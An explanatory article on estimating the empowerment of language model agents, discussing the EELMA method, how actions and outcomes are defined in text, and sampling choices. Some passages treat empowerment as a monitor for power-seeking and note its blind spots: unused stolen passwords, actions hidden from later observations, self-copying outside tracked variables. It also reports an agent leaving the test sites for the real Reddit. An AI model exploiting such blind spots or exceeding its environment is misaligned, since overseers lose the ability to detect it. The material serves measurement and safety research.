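# Estimating the empowerment of language model agents in text games, on websites and with software tools

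## What empowerment measures in a language model agent

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a measure for any creature or machine that can sense and act. For most of the following twenty years, researchers computed it in mazes, puzzles and other small simulated worlds. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, extended it to programs that read text and act by writing commands, using an estimation method called EELMA. The first version of the paper appeared in September 2025, and the final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

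### The agent loop

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a program. The program shows the model a text, called an observation, and the model writes an action. The program then carries out the action and shows the model the next observation.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a test environment of websites in which the observation consists of the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the page in view. That content can be given as an accessibility tree, a pared-down list of the page's headings, links, buttons and text fields. Suppose the task is to find the price range of a Canon photo printer on a shopping site. The first observation is the shop's home page as text, including a search box numbered 164. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then a command to type "Canon photo printer" into element 164. The browser executes the command,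 and the next observation is a page of search results. The agent may also click, scroll or go to another address, and it ends the run with a stop command that contains its answer. In *NNetNav* (2024), a project that trains browser agents, the exploring agents may issue up to 40 actions before stopping. The recorded sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

The shop also has an underlying state, which the text only partly describes. The state includes the contents of the cart, the orders in the database and whether the agent is logged in. Many different texts can describe the same state, and this is the main technical obstacle to measuring empowerment in such agents.

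### Mutual information

Empowerment rests on two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written $H$, is the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it: 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin, 2 bits for a fair choice among four. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another, on average. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it,

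$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known.

Take an agent that presses the left or the right button equally often, after which a lamp turns red or green. In the first line below the button always fixes the colour, and in the second the wiring gives the wrong colour one time in ten:

- Reliable wiring: 1 − 0 = 1 bit.
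- Faulty wiring: 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A fault rate of one in two would bring the figure to zero, because the button would then say nothing about the lamp.

### Potential empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues started from the thought that money in the bank, rank in a chimpanzee group and sugar around a bacterium have something in common. Each leaves its owner with more options. The obvious way to put a number on this is to count the actions available, and they rejected it, since several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They treated actions as signals sent into a channel and the agent's later sensor readings as the signals that come out at the other end. Empowerment, in their definition, is the capacity of that channel:

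$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $p(a)$ assigns a probability to each action. The formula takes the largest mutual information that any choice of $p(a)$ can give. In the original definition, $A$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, and the outcome is what the sensor registers $n$ steps later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, point out that taking the maximum assumes the controller is free to act in any way. The result measures what an agent could do from its current state, regardless of how it usually acts, so recent work calls it potential empowerment.

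A hall with four doors shows how empowerment behaves. The agent chooses each door equally often, which also attains the maximum in these three cases.

| Where the doors lead | Uncertainty about the room | Uncertainty once the door is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each door to a different room | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| All four doors to one room | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
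| Any door to a room drawn at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The agent has four actions in every row, but in the second row they all have the same effect, and in the third their effects can't be predicted. Salge and colleagues show that when outcomes are deterministic, as in the first two rows, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. For example, a maze square from which an agent can reach 16 squares in the allotted number of moves has 4 bits of potential empowerment.

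### Effective empowerment

Suppose each door in the hall again leads to a different room, but the agent always takes the first door. The potential empowerment of the hall is still 2 bits. The mutual information between the agent's actions and the rooms it reaches is 0, because it always chooses the same door and enters the same room.

That second quantity, computed under the agent's actual way of acting (its policy), is effective empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, introduced the term, and Song and colleagues adopted it for language model agents. For a current state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and a later state $s_*$,

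$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right],$$

and the effective empowerment of the agent is the average of this over the states it visits. The fraction compares how likely a future was given the action with how likely it was before anyone knew the action. For the agent that always takes the first door, both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is 0. For one that takes each door a quarter of the time they are 1 and ¼, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2 bits. The later state lies a randomly drawn number of steps ahead, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead it tends to be. Song and colleagues also compute a version for one particular action in one state, state-action empowerment, in order to pick out influential moves.

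An agent's effective empowerment cannot exceed the potential empowerment of its situation, provided both are calculated with the same actions and look equally far ahead. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe potential empowerment as the highest effective empowerment attainable from a state. They illustrate the difference with a hiker, who is in control while standing at a summit from which many trails lead down, and exerts control by taking one of them. They credit the distinction to Capdepuy, who called the effective kind "actualized empowerment". *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "on-policy empowerment". Myers and colleagues sum the mutual information over a whole run, giving later steps less weight, whereas Song and colleagues take an average over states, so their figures are on different scales.

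The practical reason to use effective empowerment is that it can be estimated from recordings. Myers and colleagues note that they have samples only from the policies in use, and none from the stronger policies that the maximum would have to include. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, add that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard procedure for finding the maximum, cannot solve the problem exactly in settings with very many states. An agent that can type any text into a search box has too many possible ways of acting to search through them all.

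But the change of definition alters what a high or low number means, because effective empowerment depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is as well as on what the situation permits. In a hall with four doors, the maximum is 2 bits. An agent that takes the first door 97 percent of the time, and each of the others 1 percent, has about 0.24 bits, while one that picks uniformly at random has the full 2. Over longer stretches the random agent loses this advantage, since its later moves erase the effect of the first one. A skilful agent with one fixed destination also scores low, because it ends up in the same place whichever way it sets out.

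Explanations of effective empowerment often describe what an agent could do rather than what it does. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, compare two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and assign the higher effective empowerment to the key-holder even if it never chooses to leave. By the definition above, a key that the agent never uses adds to its potential empowerment but not to its effective empowerment. The lay summary that accompanies *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* has the same ambiguity when it describes the measure as the number of futures an agent "can navigate toward". The difference matters for detecting an agent that is accumulating power, because a stolen password raises the agent's potential empowerment but doesn't change its effective empowerment while it goes unused.

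### Why anyone applied it to language model agents

Researchers usually evaluate an agent by writing tasks, writing a check for each one and counting successes. Song and colleagues object that this is laborious, and that a test built around a few end goals may miss an agent pursuing other goals. Their estimator needs no hand-written goals because its input is triples of an observation, an action and a later observation, with no information about rewards or success.

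Goals still play a part in producing the recordings. Song and colleagues prompted their agents with a range of goals so that the behaviour would vary, and for WebArena they had a language model write additional ones. Some variety is necessary because a competent agent sent through the hall on the same errand every time will take the same door every time, and its effective empowerment will be near zero. The method saves researchers from writing tasks by hand and checking whether each run succeeded, but the estimate still depends on which goals the agent is given.

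The project behind EELMA began in the winter 2024–25 round of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs researchers in AI safety with mentors. Its project page, MATS's *EELMA*, presents empowerment as a measure of power. The page warns that agents with access to real tools may come to seek power, describes power loosely as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and complains that no empirical method exists for measuring it in such agents. EELMA is to fill the gap and to become a "practical control system for monitoring power-seeking behavior". (The page cites the September 2025 version of the paper, so some of its wording may be later than the project itself.)

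The central hypothesis of the ICML paper is instead that empowerment is a proxy for general capability, based partly on a theorem by Myers and colleagues that links empowerment to average reward under strong assumptions. Power is less prominent, appearing in a case study of an agent that finds a password and logs in, and in an appendix titled "Empowerment as Proxy for Power". The paper acknowledges in another appendix that high empowerment does not necessarily make an agent power-seeking. Yang and colleagues, who share a senior author with the EELMA paper, still cite it as a measurement of the power of language model agents.

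These two claims need different evidence. If empowerment measures capability, agents with more of it should do better at tasks. If it measures power, it should rise when an agent gains access or resources, even when the task doesn't require them. The hall example is a reason for some caution about both claims. Locking three of the four doors reduces the empowerment of every agent inside to zero without making any of them less able, so a comparison between agents means little unless they face the same environment. A capable agent can also score low because it has settled on one good course of action.

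### Why counting fails on text

To compute effective empowerment in a small game, one counts which later states followed each state and action in the trajectories, divides the counts by their totals to get probabilities, and puts these into the formula. Tower of Hanoi with four disks and three rods has 81 arrangements and six possible instructions (move the top disk from one rod to another), so the table of counts has 486 rows. Song and colleagues could fill it from 800 recorded runs, and they used such counts as reference values to check EELMA in their games.

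The tally works only if a state can be recognised when it recurs. A program that compares strings cannot do this with ordinary language, because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as separate states. The resulting estimate can be too low or too high, as in the example of the hall with four doors. If the hall is described in new words on every visit, each description occurs only once, with a single choice of door. There is then no variation in action within each supposed state, and the estimate is 0 bits when the correct value is 2. If the hall's description stays the same but the rooms are described in new words each time, every visit seems to end somewhere unique. The estimate is then 2 bits even if all four doors open on the same room.

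Song and colleagues tested this by having a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reword the observations from their games in as many ways as it could, while the underlying positions stayed the same. The counted value fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits in Gridworld, a game of moving around boxes on a small board, and from 0.295 to 0.082 bits in Tower of Hanoi. String matching may not account for all of the drop in Tower of Hanoi, because some rewordings garbled the position they described. In one example, the disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a rod became "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

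The problem is worse on web pages, even when nobody deliberately rewords the text. In the WebArena experiments, a single observation could be up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and changing any line creates a new state in the table. EELMA compares texts by their embeddings instead of using a table. Embeddings are vectors that a neural network assigns so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

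## What counts as an action and as a resulting state in text

To compute mutual information, a researcher needs a list of actions the agent might take and a list of states that might follow. The rules of Tower of Hanoi supply both. A language model agent produces a stream of text, so the researcher has to decide where one action ends and the next begins, and which differences between later situations make them separate states. These decisions can move the result from zero to its maximum for the same agent and environment.

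The information can never exceed the uncertainty about the action or the uncertainty about the outcome:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \le \min\{H(A\mid s),\ H(S'\mid s)\}.$$

Dividing actions more finely raises the first limit, and dividing states more finely raises the second. The information rises only if the newly separated actions lead to different outcomes. Tower of Hanoi with three rods has six instructions, which would allow 2.58 bits if each had a different result. But when all the disks are on one rod, two instructions move the smallest disk and the other four do nothing, because they try to take a disk from an empty rod. There are then three possible results, so the limit one step ahead is 1.58 bits. In every other arrangement, three moves are legal and the remaining instructions do nothing, so there are four possible results and the limit is 2 bits.

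### Units of action

The smallest unit that could count as an action is a single token. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then has 100,000 possible actions, each carrying up to 16.6 bits. Treating tokens as actions makes sense where every token changes the state. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) study a programmer working with an assistant that suggests code. The programmer's action is to accept or reject the suggestion and then write one token, or else to finish the program. The state is the program text so far, so each new token changes it. On a shopping site, by contrast, nothing happens until the model finishes writing a command, so a token affects the site only through the command it belongs to.

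At the other extreme, the action could be the model's whole message, including its reasoning. There are $10^{1000}$ possible messages of 200 tokens with the same vocabulary, so in practice no two messages match. Most of this variety never reaches the environment, because the program around the model extracts the command and discards the rest. Writing $M$ for the message and $A$ for the command inside it, the next state of the site depends on $M$ only through $A$, and therefore

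$$I(M;S'\mid s) = I(A;S'\mid s).$$

The equality can fail for later states. A message that includes a plan to log in and then open the settings predicts later pages better than its final click does. If the reasoning stays in the agent's context, it may also influence later commands. Song and colleagues define the action separately from the reasoning. They treat the reasoning, the system prompt and any memory as part of what the choice of action depends on.

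The parsed command lies between these extremes. The WebArena agents in the experiments had twelve commands, including click, type, scroll, goto and stop. If only the command's name counts, there are twelve actions, and each choice carries at most 3.58 bits. Clicking "Delete account" and clicking "Help" would then be the same action. If its arguments count too, a page with 64 links offers 64 different clicks. The type command accepts any text and goto accepts any address, so the number of actions has no limit. The full command is the natural unit for one-step effects because it is everything the browser receives.

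The stop command ends the run, whatever answer the agent gives with it. On a task such as finding the price range of a printer, that answer determines whether the run counts as a success, but no page follows it. A measure based on later pages therefore does not reflect the choice of answer.

Element numbers cause a smaller problem. A command to click element 164 refers to whatever has that number on the current page. If a researcher treats two listings of a page as the same state, but one has an extra line that shifts the numbering, the number no longer identifies the same button in both. The researcher then has to rewrite the action as something like "click Add to cart".

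Tool calls raise the same questions about arguments. An agent might have a function called `transfer(account, amount)`, with 50 possible accounts and whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 1,000. Counting only the function name gives one action, while counting each combination of arguments gives 50,000, or up to 15.6 bits. Whether a transfer of $500 should count as different from one of $501 depends on the outcome of interest. The balances will differ, but what the agent can afford to do next will usually be the same. A search tool may also return identical results for arguments that differ only in spelling, such as "Canon printer" and "canon printer". Treating these as separate actions spreads the same recordings over more rows of the table. Merging calls that look alike is risky too, since a login can fail because of one wrong character in the password.

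A sequence of calls can achieve things that no single call can. Logging in may take a username, a password and a click. Klyubin and colleagues used sequences in the original definition of empowerment, but the number of sequences grows very quickly with length. In Gridworld with four boxes, an agent can try to move itself or any box in four directions, which makes 20 commands and 8,000 sequences of three. Many of these sequences have the same result. An agent in open space with no box beside it can reach only five states in one step, because each command either moves it to one of four new squares or changes nothing.

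A fixed sequence also leaves out the agent's ability to read each reply before choosing the next call. Ji and colleagues, in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, find three units in earlier work: the next action, a sequence of actions, and the index of a closed-loop policy, which is a label for a way of behaving that responds to what happens. They use the third and call each policy a skill.

The nearest equivalent for a language model agent would be the instruction it receives. If four equally likely errands reliably send an agent to four different rooms, the errand gives 2 bits of information about where the agent ends up. An agent that often gets lost would score lower. This would measure competence better than the information in a single click does, and it wouldn't penalise a skilful agent for taking the same route on the same errand every time. But the researcher would have to supply the errands.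 Song and colleagues instead use the single next action.

The available actions and their effects can change during a run, whatever unit is counted as an action. MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, an undated plan for the EELMA project, lists this as a difficulty. After an agent logs in as an administrator, the click command is the same as before but there are new things to click. If the agent installs a program, it may gain commands that weren't on the list at the start.

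### Candidates for the resulting state

The literal text is the easiest resulting state to record, but then even a changed date or advertisement counts as a new state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey language models and programs that predict how an agent's action will change a text environment. They describe textual states as ambiguous and not limited to a fixed vocabulary, and say there is rarely one correct next state.

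Comparing texts by meaning lets two descriptions of the same situation count as one state, but how similar two texts are depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose two account pages are identical except for one line, which reads "Role: guest" on the first and "Role: administrator" on the second. The pages are nearly the same to someone summarising them, but very different to someone asking what the agent can do next. Li and colleagues point out that web pages run to thousands of tokens while a typical action alters only a handful of elements, so a method that measures overall similarity may miss the effect of an action.

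Some simulators in their survey predict only the change, for example "the printer is now in the cart". A researcher could use this description as the outcome. This loses no information when the outcome is one step ahead, because the measure already takes the starting state as known, and the starting state plus the change gives the new state. If the outcome is several steps ahead, the researcher has to add up the changes.

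A researcher who runs the website can avoid relying on wording by reading the resulting state from the site's database. This is closest to the definition used by Song and colleagues, who define empowerment over the underlying state instead of sensor readings and use observations only to estimate it. The difference is large for a web agent because much of its work is reading. An agent that looks through twenty product pages controls what it sees without changing the shop's list of orders.

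The database has a problem similar to the one with timestamps. A web server normally logs the requests it receives. If the log counts as part of the state, every request leaves a permanent trace, even when it achieved nothing.

The last candidate is the transcript in the agent's context, which contains its instructions, the observations so far and its own earlier actions. MATS proposed something similar in the early plan, which mentions browsing patterns and histories of code changes as states. The trouble is that the next transcript includes the action. Anyone who reads it knows what the agent did, so $H(A\mid s,S')=0$ and

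$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s).$$

The measure then shows only how unpredictable the agent is. The program text that Ellis and colleagues use as a state nearly has this property. They exploit it by using a language model's likelihoods to find predictable boilerplate, which carries little information about the future.

The table compares some of these definitions. In each row, the agent chooses each of four options equally often, and the outcome is the state one step later. The database here excludes any log.

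| What the agent chooses | Next text | Database | Permissions only | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four product pages to open | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Which of four printers to put in the cart, with the cart then shown | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Which of four roles to give a user, with the reply always "Done" | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Which of four answers to submit with the stop command | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

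An empowerment estimate for a text agent is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of the outcome. Someone worried about an agent gaining control of a system will care most about the third row, where the estimate is zero if the outcome is defined as the next text.

### Counting literal strings

Literal text can make an estimate too high or too low, as in the hall with four doors. A small example from a shopping site shows the size of each error. An agent visits a product page eight times. It clicks "Add to cart" on four visits and "Add to wish list" on the other four. Its session has expired, so both clicks lead to the login page, and the correct estimate is 0 bits.

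Now suppose the login page prints the time to the second. The eight visits produce eight different texts, each occurring once, so the uncertainty about the next text is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. After either click there are four equally frequent texts, which leaves $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The estimate from these counts is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit, the full entropy of the agent's choice between the two buttons. It is this high because each text followed only one click and so identifies that click, even though the click did not affect the text.

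If the session is valid and the buttons work, one click leads to the cart and the other to the wish list, so the correct value is 1 bit. But if the timestamp is on the product page instead, each of the eight current texts occurs only once and the count gives 0, as it did for the hall described in new words on every visit.

Actions that never recur produce a similar error. For example, a site might send the agent to one of two pages at random, regardless of which button it clicks. If the researcher treats the model's whole message as the action, every message occurs once and has one result, so the messages appear to determine the page even though it was chosen at random.

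| Situation | Correct value | Counted value |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks have no effect; every later text is unique | 0 bits | 3 − 2 = 1 bit |
| Clicks work; every current text is unique | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The site chooses between two pages at random; every message is unique | 0 bits | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |

More recordings don't help. With 800 visits instead of eight, the first row becomes 9.64 − 8.64, which is still 1 bit. If current texts occasionally recur, the estimate depends on how often. Suppose each product-page text occurs exactly twice, the agent picks one of two buttons at random, and every later text is unique. In half of these pairs of visits, the agent clicks the same button twice, which gives 0 bits. In the other half it clicks both buttons, which gives 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, but this describes only the recordings, not the site.

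When every current text and every later text is unique, counting gives an estimate of 0, because no current state recurs. This helps explain why the counted values fell when Song and colleagues had a language model reword the observations in their games. They say that counting underestimates empowerment, but a tool that answers a familiar request with a new timestamp or a newly worded error can raise the estimate.

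### Restricting the outcome to chosen variables

Even if the state were read perfectly, empowerment would still include some control that nobody cares about. For example, an agent that can set a page's background to any of 1,024 colours has 10 bits of control over it. Ji and colleagues make the general point that an agent may obtain high empowerment by altering unimportant variables. Their remedy is to calculate empowerment over a selected part of the state.

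They apply it in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies. The full observation has 1,345 numbers, and there are 17 actions. They count only changes in the agent's inventory as the outcome, because they don't want to reward precise control over health, hunger and thirst, which an agent could gain by learning a skill that lowers its own health. In a simulation of an ant-like robot with a ball, they compare counting all 42 variables, including joint angles, with counting only the ball's position. In another simulation, where a gripper handles three cubes, the outcome is the cubes' positions. The agent still uses the full observation when choosing what to do.

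The excluded variables can still matter indirectly. Agents trained in Crafter to seek empowerment learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear, even though a house isn't in the inventory. This is plausibly because an agent has to survive to collect anything later.

A text agent's outcome could be limited in the same way, for example to the accounts it can enter, the permissions it holds and the money it can spend. Timestamps and page colours would disappear from the calculation. If $V$ is the selected part of the state, then

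$$I(A;V\mid s)\le I(A;S'\mid s),$$

so the restriction can remove information but can't create any.

An explicit list of state variables requires someone to decide beforehand what matters, and part of the appeal of a measure without goals was avoiding such decisions. A researcher who tracks only permissions and balances will miss an agent that copies itself to another server. In their web experiments, Song and colleagues use the text of the page instead. This keeps the method general, but how much each difference counts then depends on the embedding model, which nobody trained to recognise power. For monitoring, an explicit list seems preferable, with an estimate over the whole page as a second check for anything the list omits.

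### Partial observation

Song and colleagues set out their method as if the agent could see the complete state. An appendix gives the alternative for agents that can't, replacing both states with observations:

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,I(o_*;a\mid o)\,].$$

Here $o$ is the current observation, $a$ the action and $o_*$ a later observation. The formula is simple, and they present it as an easy extension. But the two versions can give very different answers when observations leave out information, as web pages and tool replies almost always do.

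An action can change the underlying state without the next observation showing it. For example, an agent may give a user a new role and receive the reply "Done" whichever role it chose, schedule a payment for next month, or send an email that nobody answers during the run. A later observation may reveal the change if the agent happens to open the right page, but an agent that hides what it has done, or moves on, will leave little for the estimator to find. Conversely, scrolling changes the visible text but nothing on the server. A change in what the agent can do may also appear in neither the page nor the database, as when it has read a password and holds it only in its context.

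An incomplete view of the current state causes a different error. Suppose the agent with two buttons and a lamp could be in either of two rooms with identical descriptions. In one, the left button turns the lamp red and the right one turns it green, and in the other the wiring is reversed. Each room gives the agent 1 bit of control, but an observer who can't tell the rooms apart sees red and green equally often after either button and calculates 0 bits.

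The estimate can also be too high. For example, a home page might look the same whether or not the agent is logged in. An agent with memory knows its login status, and might click "Orders" when it is logged in and "Help" when it isn't. The click then reveals the login status, which predicts many of the later pages. An estimate based on the home page alone counts that information as the click's influence, although the click had no effect on the login. Song and colleagues gave some of their game agents up to three previous steps as memory, so those agents could act on information that their current observation did not contain.

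Including more history in the current state, such as the last few observations and actions, would reduce this error. But it would also make exact repeats rarer, which brings back the problem of counting, and the agent's actions from each state would vary less.

### Whether the goal belongs to the observation

The text an agent reads often includes its task, and counting the task as part of the current state can greatly change the estimate of the agent's empowerment. Suppose researchers put an agent in the hall with four doors to four rooms and give it four errands equally often, one for each room, and it always takes the right door. If the state is the hall alone, the agent uses all four doors and its effective empowerment is 2 bits. If the state also includes the errand, the agent takes only one door in each state and its effective empowerment is 0.

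Leaving the goal out of the state seems the better choice here, but it allows another kind of error. For example, an agent on a shopping site might scroll down at the start of every errand that ends on the orders page, and up at the start of every errand that ends on the reviews page. The scrolling doesn't determine where the agent goes, but an observer who doesn't know the errand can predict the final page from the scroll direction, and so calculates 1 bit. Including the errand in the state gives the correct figure, 0 bits. The classical definition avoids this error because its actions come from a probability distribution that is independent of the errand. Effective empowerment also includes the information that an action carries about the agent's purpose.

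The prompts that Song and colleagues used differ in whether each observation includes the goal. In Gridworld the goal appears in the opening instructions, and the observation at each step contains only the positions of the agent and the boxes. In Tower of Hanoi the agent sees the goal arrangement beside the current one at every step. In WebArena it sees the objective at every step, along with the page, its address and the previous action. Song and colleagues state that the estimator never refers to task goals, which would be true only if they removed the goal text from these observations before computing the embeddings.

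In Tower of Hanoi, the state appears to leave out the goal. The paper's examples of reworded observations describe the three rods and include no goal, and it reports the reference values by arrangement of the disks. Pairing each of the 81 arrangements with each of 81 possible goals would have given 6,561 states and, with six instructions, a table of 39,366 rows, which the 800 runs could hardly have filled. For WebArena, the paper doesn't make clear whether the state includes the goal. Its appendix lists the page and the objective as separate parts of each recorded trajectory, but the description of the training procedure doesn't specify which parts went into the embedding. The code used to prepare the observations would settle this.

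The line that records the previous action could distort the WebArena figures more directly. If the embedding included this line, the observation after a click would contain the click command, so an estimator could recognise the action from the next text even when the click had done nothing. The information one step ahead would rise to the full entropy of the action, as it does with a transcript. The distortion would be weaker further ahead, because the line would contain a later command.

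## How trajectories and rollouts are sampled

Once the actions and outcomes are defined, a researcher needs many examples of an outcome following an action. The researcher can take these from recorded runs by picking a step and a later observation from the same run. Alternatively, the researcher can return the environment to a chosen state, try several actions from it, and record what follows each one. The two methods measure different things, and the second takes much more work on a website that stores every order and message.

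### Recorded runs and restored states

Estimating effective empowerment requires knowing what an agent tends to do and what tends to happen afterwards, and recorded runs show both. Song and colleagues estimate it this way in all their environments. But recordings contain nothing about actions the agent never took, and little about rare ones. If an agent clicks "Delete account" on one visit in a thousand, it takes about 10,000 visits to collect ten examples.

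If the researcher restores the state before each rollout, ten examples of that click take ten rollouts. The researcher also chooses the action, so it can't depend on anything hidden, such as the agent's errand or whether it is logged in. The rollouts give a table of $p(s' \mid a)$, the probability of each outcome after each action. Weighting the actions by how often the agent takes them gives effective empowerment in that state, and weighting them to maximise the mutual information between action and outcome gives potential empowerment.

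Rollouts longer than one step need a rule for choosing the actions after the first. If the agent chooses them, it may undo a first action it wouldn't have taken itself. For example, if an agent trying to buy a printer is forced to click "Help", it will probably go straight back to the shop, and the effect of the click will be gone after a few steps. If the later actions are random, the table describes a situation that the agent would never produce.

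To restore a website to an earlier state, the researcher has to reset the database, the login session and any files the agent changed, and give the agent the same transcript as before. Going back a page in the browser isn't enough, because it doesn't undo changes such as a placed order. Studying a single state with four actions and ten 20-step rollouts per action takes 40 restorations and 800 commands. The same 800 commands would be enough for 40 ordinary runs, which would give examples from many different states. A researcher who hosts the site can restore it from a saved copy. On a live site, the researcher can't undo an email or a payment, and has to either use recorded runs or ask a language model to simulate what would have happened.

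Actions with lasting effects can also distort recorded runs. Suppose one run buys the last printer in the shop. In the next run, the product page may look the same, but clicking "Add to cart" produces an error. Unless someone resets the shop between runs, the recordings mix two different states under one description, and the click's result appears less consistent than it was in either state.

An agent may leave the test sites even when researchers host them. WebArena includes a copy of the discussion site Reddit, and in 43 of 106 runs on that copy, the model Qwen2.5-32B went to addresses outside the test environment. Song and colleagues counted 130 visits to the real Reddit and 41 to its help site. Resetting the test sites would not undo anything an agent did on those pages.

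When Ji and colleagues train agents to seek empowerment in games, one policy takes the agent to some state in each episode, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over. They don't have to restore earlier states, because the next episode tries another skill from wherever the first policy leads. But few skills start from exactly the same state, so a neural network has to generalise between similar states. On a website, this would mean letting the agent browse for a while and then giving it a new task.

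### The geometric draw

A researcher using recorded runs has to decide how far ahead to look. Song and colleagues draw the distance at random from a geometric distribution, which gives a future $k$ steps ahead the weight

$$(1-\gamma)\gamma^k,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the current state has 10 percent of the weight, the next state 9 percent and the one after that 8.1 percent. Everything 30 or more steps ahead has $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 percent, between it.

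| $\gamma$ | Average distance | Weight 10 or more steps ahead | Weight 30 or more steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 19 steps | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 99 steps | 90% | 74% |

The choice of $\gamma$ matters a great deal for detecting an agent that prepares for something later. If an agent reads a password and first uses it 35 steps afterwards, the states that the login could have affected get only 2.5 percent of the weight at $\gamma = 0.9$, but 70 percent at $\gamma = 0.99$.

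The EELMA paper gives $\gamma = 0.9$ for a calculation in Tower of Hanoi but no value for WebArena. The rewards in an earlier version of the paper give some indication of it. On the Reddit tasks, OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 17.1 percent of the time, with an average of 19.7 steps per success and a mean discounted reward of 0.032. If each success was worth one point, discounted at every step, about 19 percent of that point was left on average. The discount factor for rewards was then at most about 0.92, because a higher one would have left more. That is compatible with 0.9, although the factor used to draw future pages may have been different.

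Song and colleagues use a formula that starts at distance zero, which is the current state, before the action can have any effect. Ji and colleagues start one step ahead. Suppose an agent picks one of four doors at random and then stays in the room behind it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, Song's formula gives 1.8 bits and Ji's gives 2 bits.

The definition compares futures the same number of steps ahead, but the estimator receives an observation, an action and a later observation without the number of steps between them. Suppose the left button turns a lamp red and then green, while the right button turns it green and then red. After one step or two, the colour reveals which button was pressed, which is 1 bit of information. If the researcher samples both distances equally often without recording them, each button leads to red half the time and green half the time, so the colour gives 0 bits of information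 about the button. Leaving out the distance can only lower the true value, but estimation errors can raise or lower the estimate.

Recorded runs also end, but the geometric distribution has no upper limit, so some draws fall beyond the end of the run. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this happens to 12 percent of draws from the start of a run with 20 observations, and to 31 percent when ten observations are left. The researcher could draw again, which shifts the weight towards the near future, or use the last state in place of everything that would have followed. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the last state this way for interactions that end early. This suits an agent that finishes its task and stops. If an agent hits a limit on the number of steps, however, it makes a page the agent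 was only passing through look like its destination.

### The entropy ceiling and the role of goals

The limit set by the uncertainty about the action holds however far ahead the researcher looks, and the proof takes one line:

$$I(A;S_* \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid s,S_*) \le H(A \mid s).$$

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. Averaging both sides over the states an agent visits shows that its effective empowerment can't exceed the average entropy of its actions.

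An agent that makes the same click on 99 percent of its visits to a page, and one other click on the rest, has at most 0.08 bits of empowerment there, even if the usual click deletes the whole site.

The main way to raise this ceiling is to vary the agent's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as how much an observer can learn about a person's goal from the states that follow. They prove that goal revelation can't exceed the information flowing from the person's actions to those states over the whole interaction, and that this information can't exceed potential empowerment over the same period. If an observer can reliably tell four equally likely goals apart, the actions must have carried at least 2 bits in total.

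The proof also shows why a long list of goals may not help. Goal revelation is limited by how much the person's behaviour varies rather than by the number of goals, and it is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever the goal. For example, a thousand shopping errands that all begin by clicking "Log in" add nothing to the estimate for the first page. Errands that begin with different searches do add to it, as long as the researcher counts the search words as part of the action.

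Pursuing a variety of goals does not guarantee achieving them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person using an interface rewired so that pursuing any goal produces the outcome of a different one. The person fails every time, but an observer who knows the wiring can still work out what the person wanted, so goal revelation is unchanged. For the same reason, a language model agent that reliably bought the wrong item for each errand could have high effective empowerment.

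Random starting states bring the agent to states that a fixed start would rarely reach, so the average covers more of the environment. But if the agent always responds to a given state and goal with the same action, varying the start doesn't change the entropy of its actions in that state. If the agent has a memory, varying the start can raise that entropy, because the agent may reach the same room by two routes and act differently depending on which it took.

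Sampling temperature directly affects the choice of action by controlling how often a language model picks words other than the most likely one. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures its commands vary more. This raises the upper limit on the empowerment estimate without making the agent any better, as with the agent that picks its door at random.

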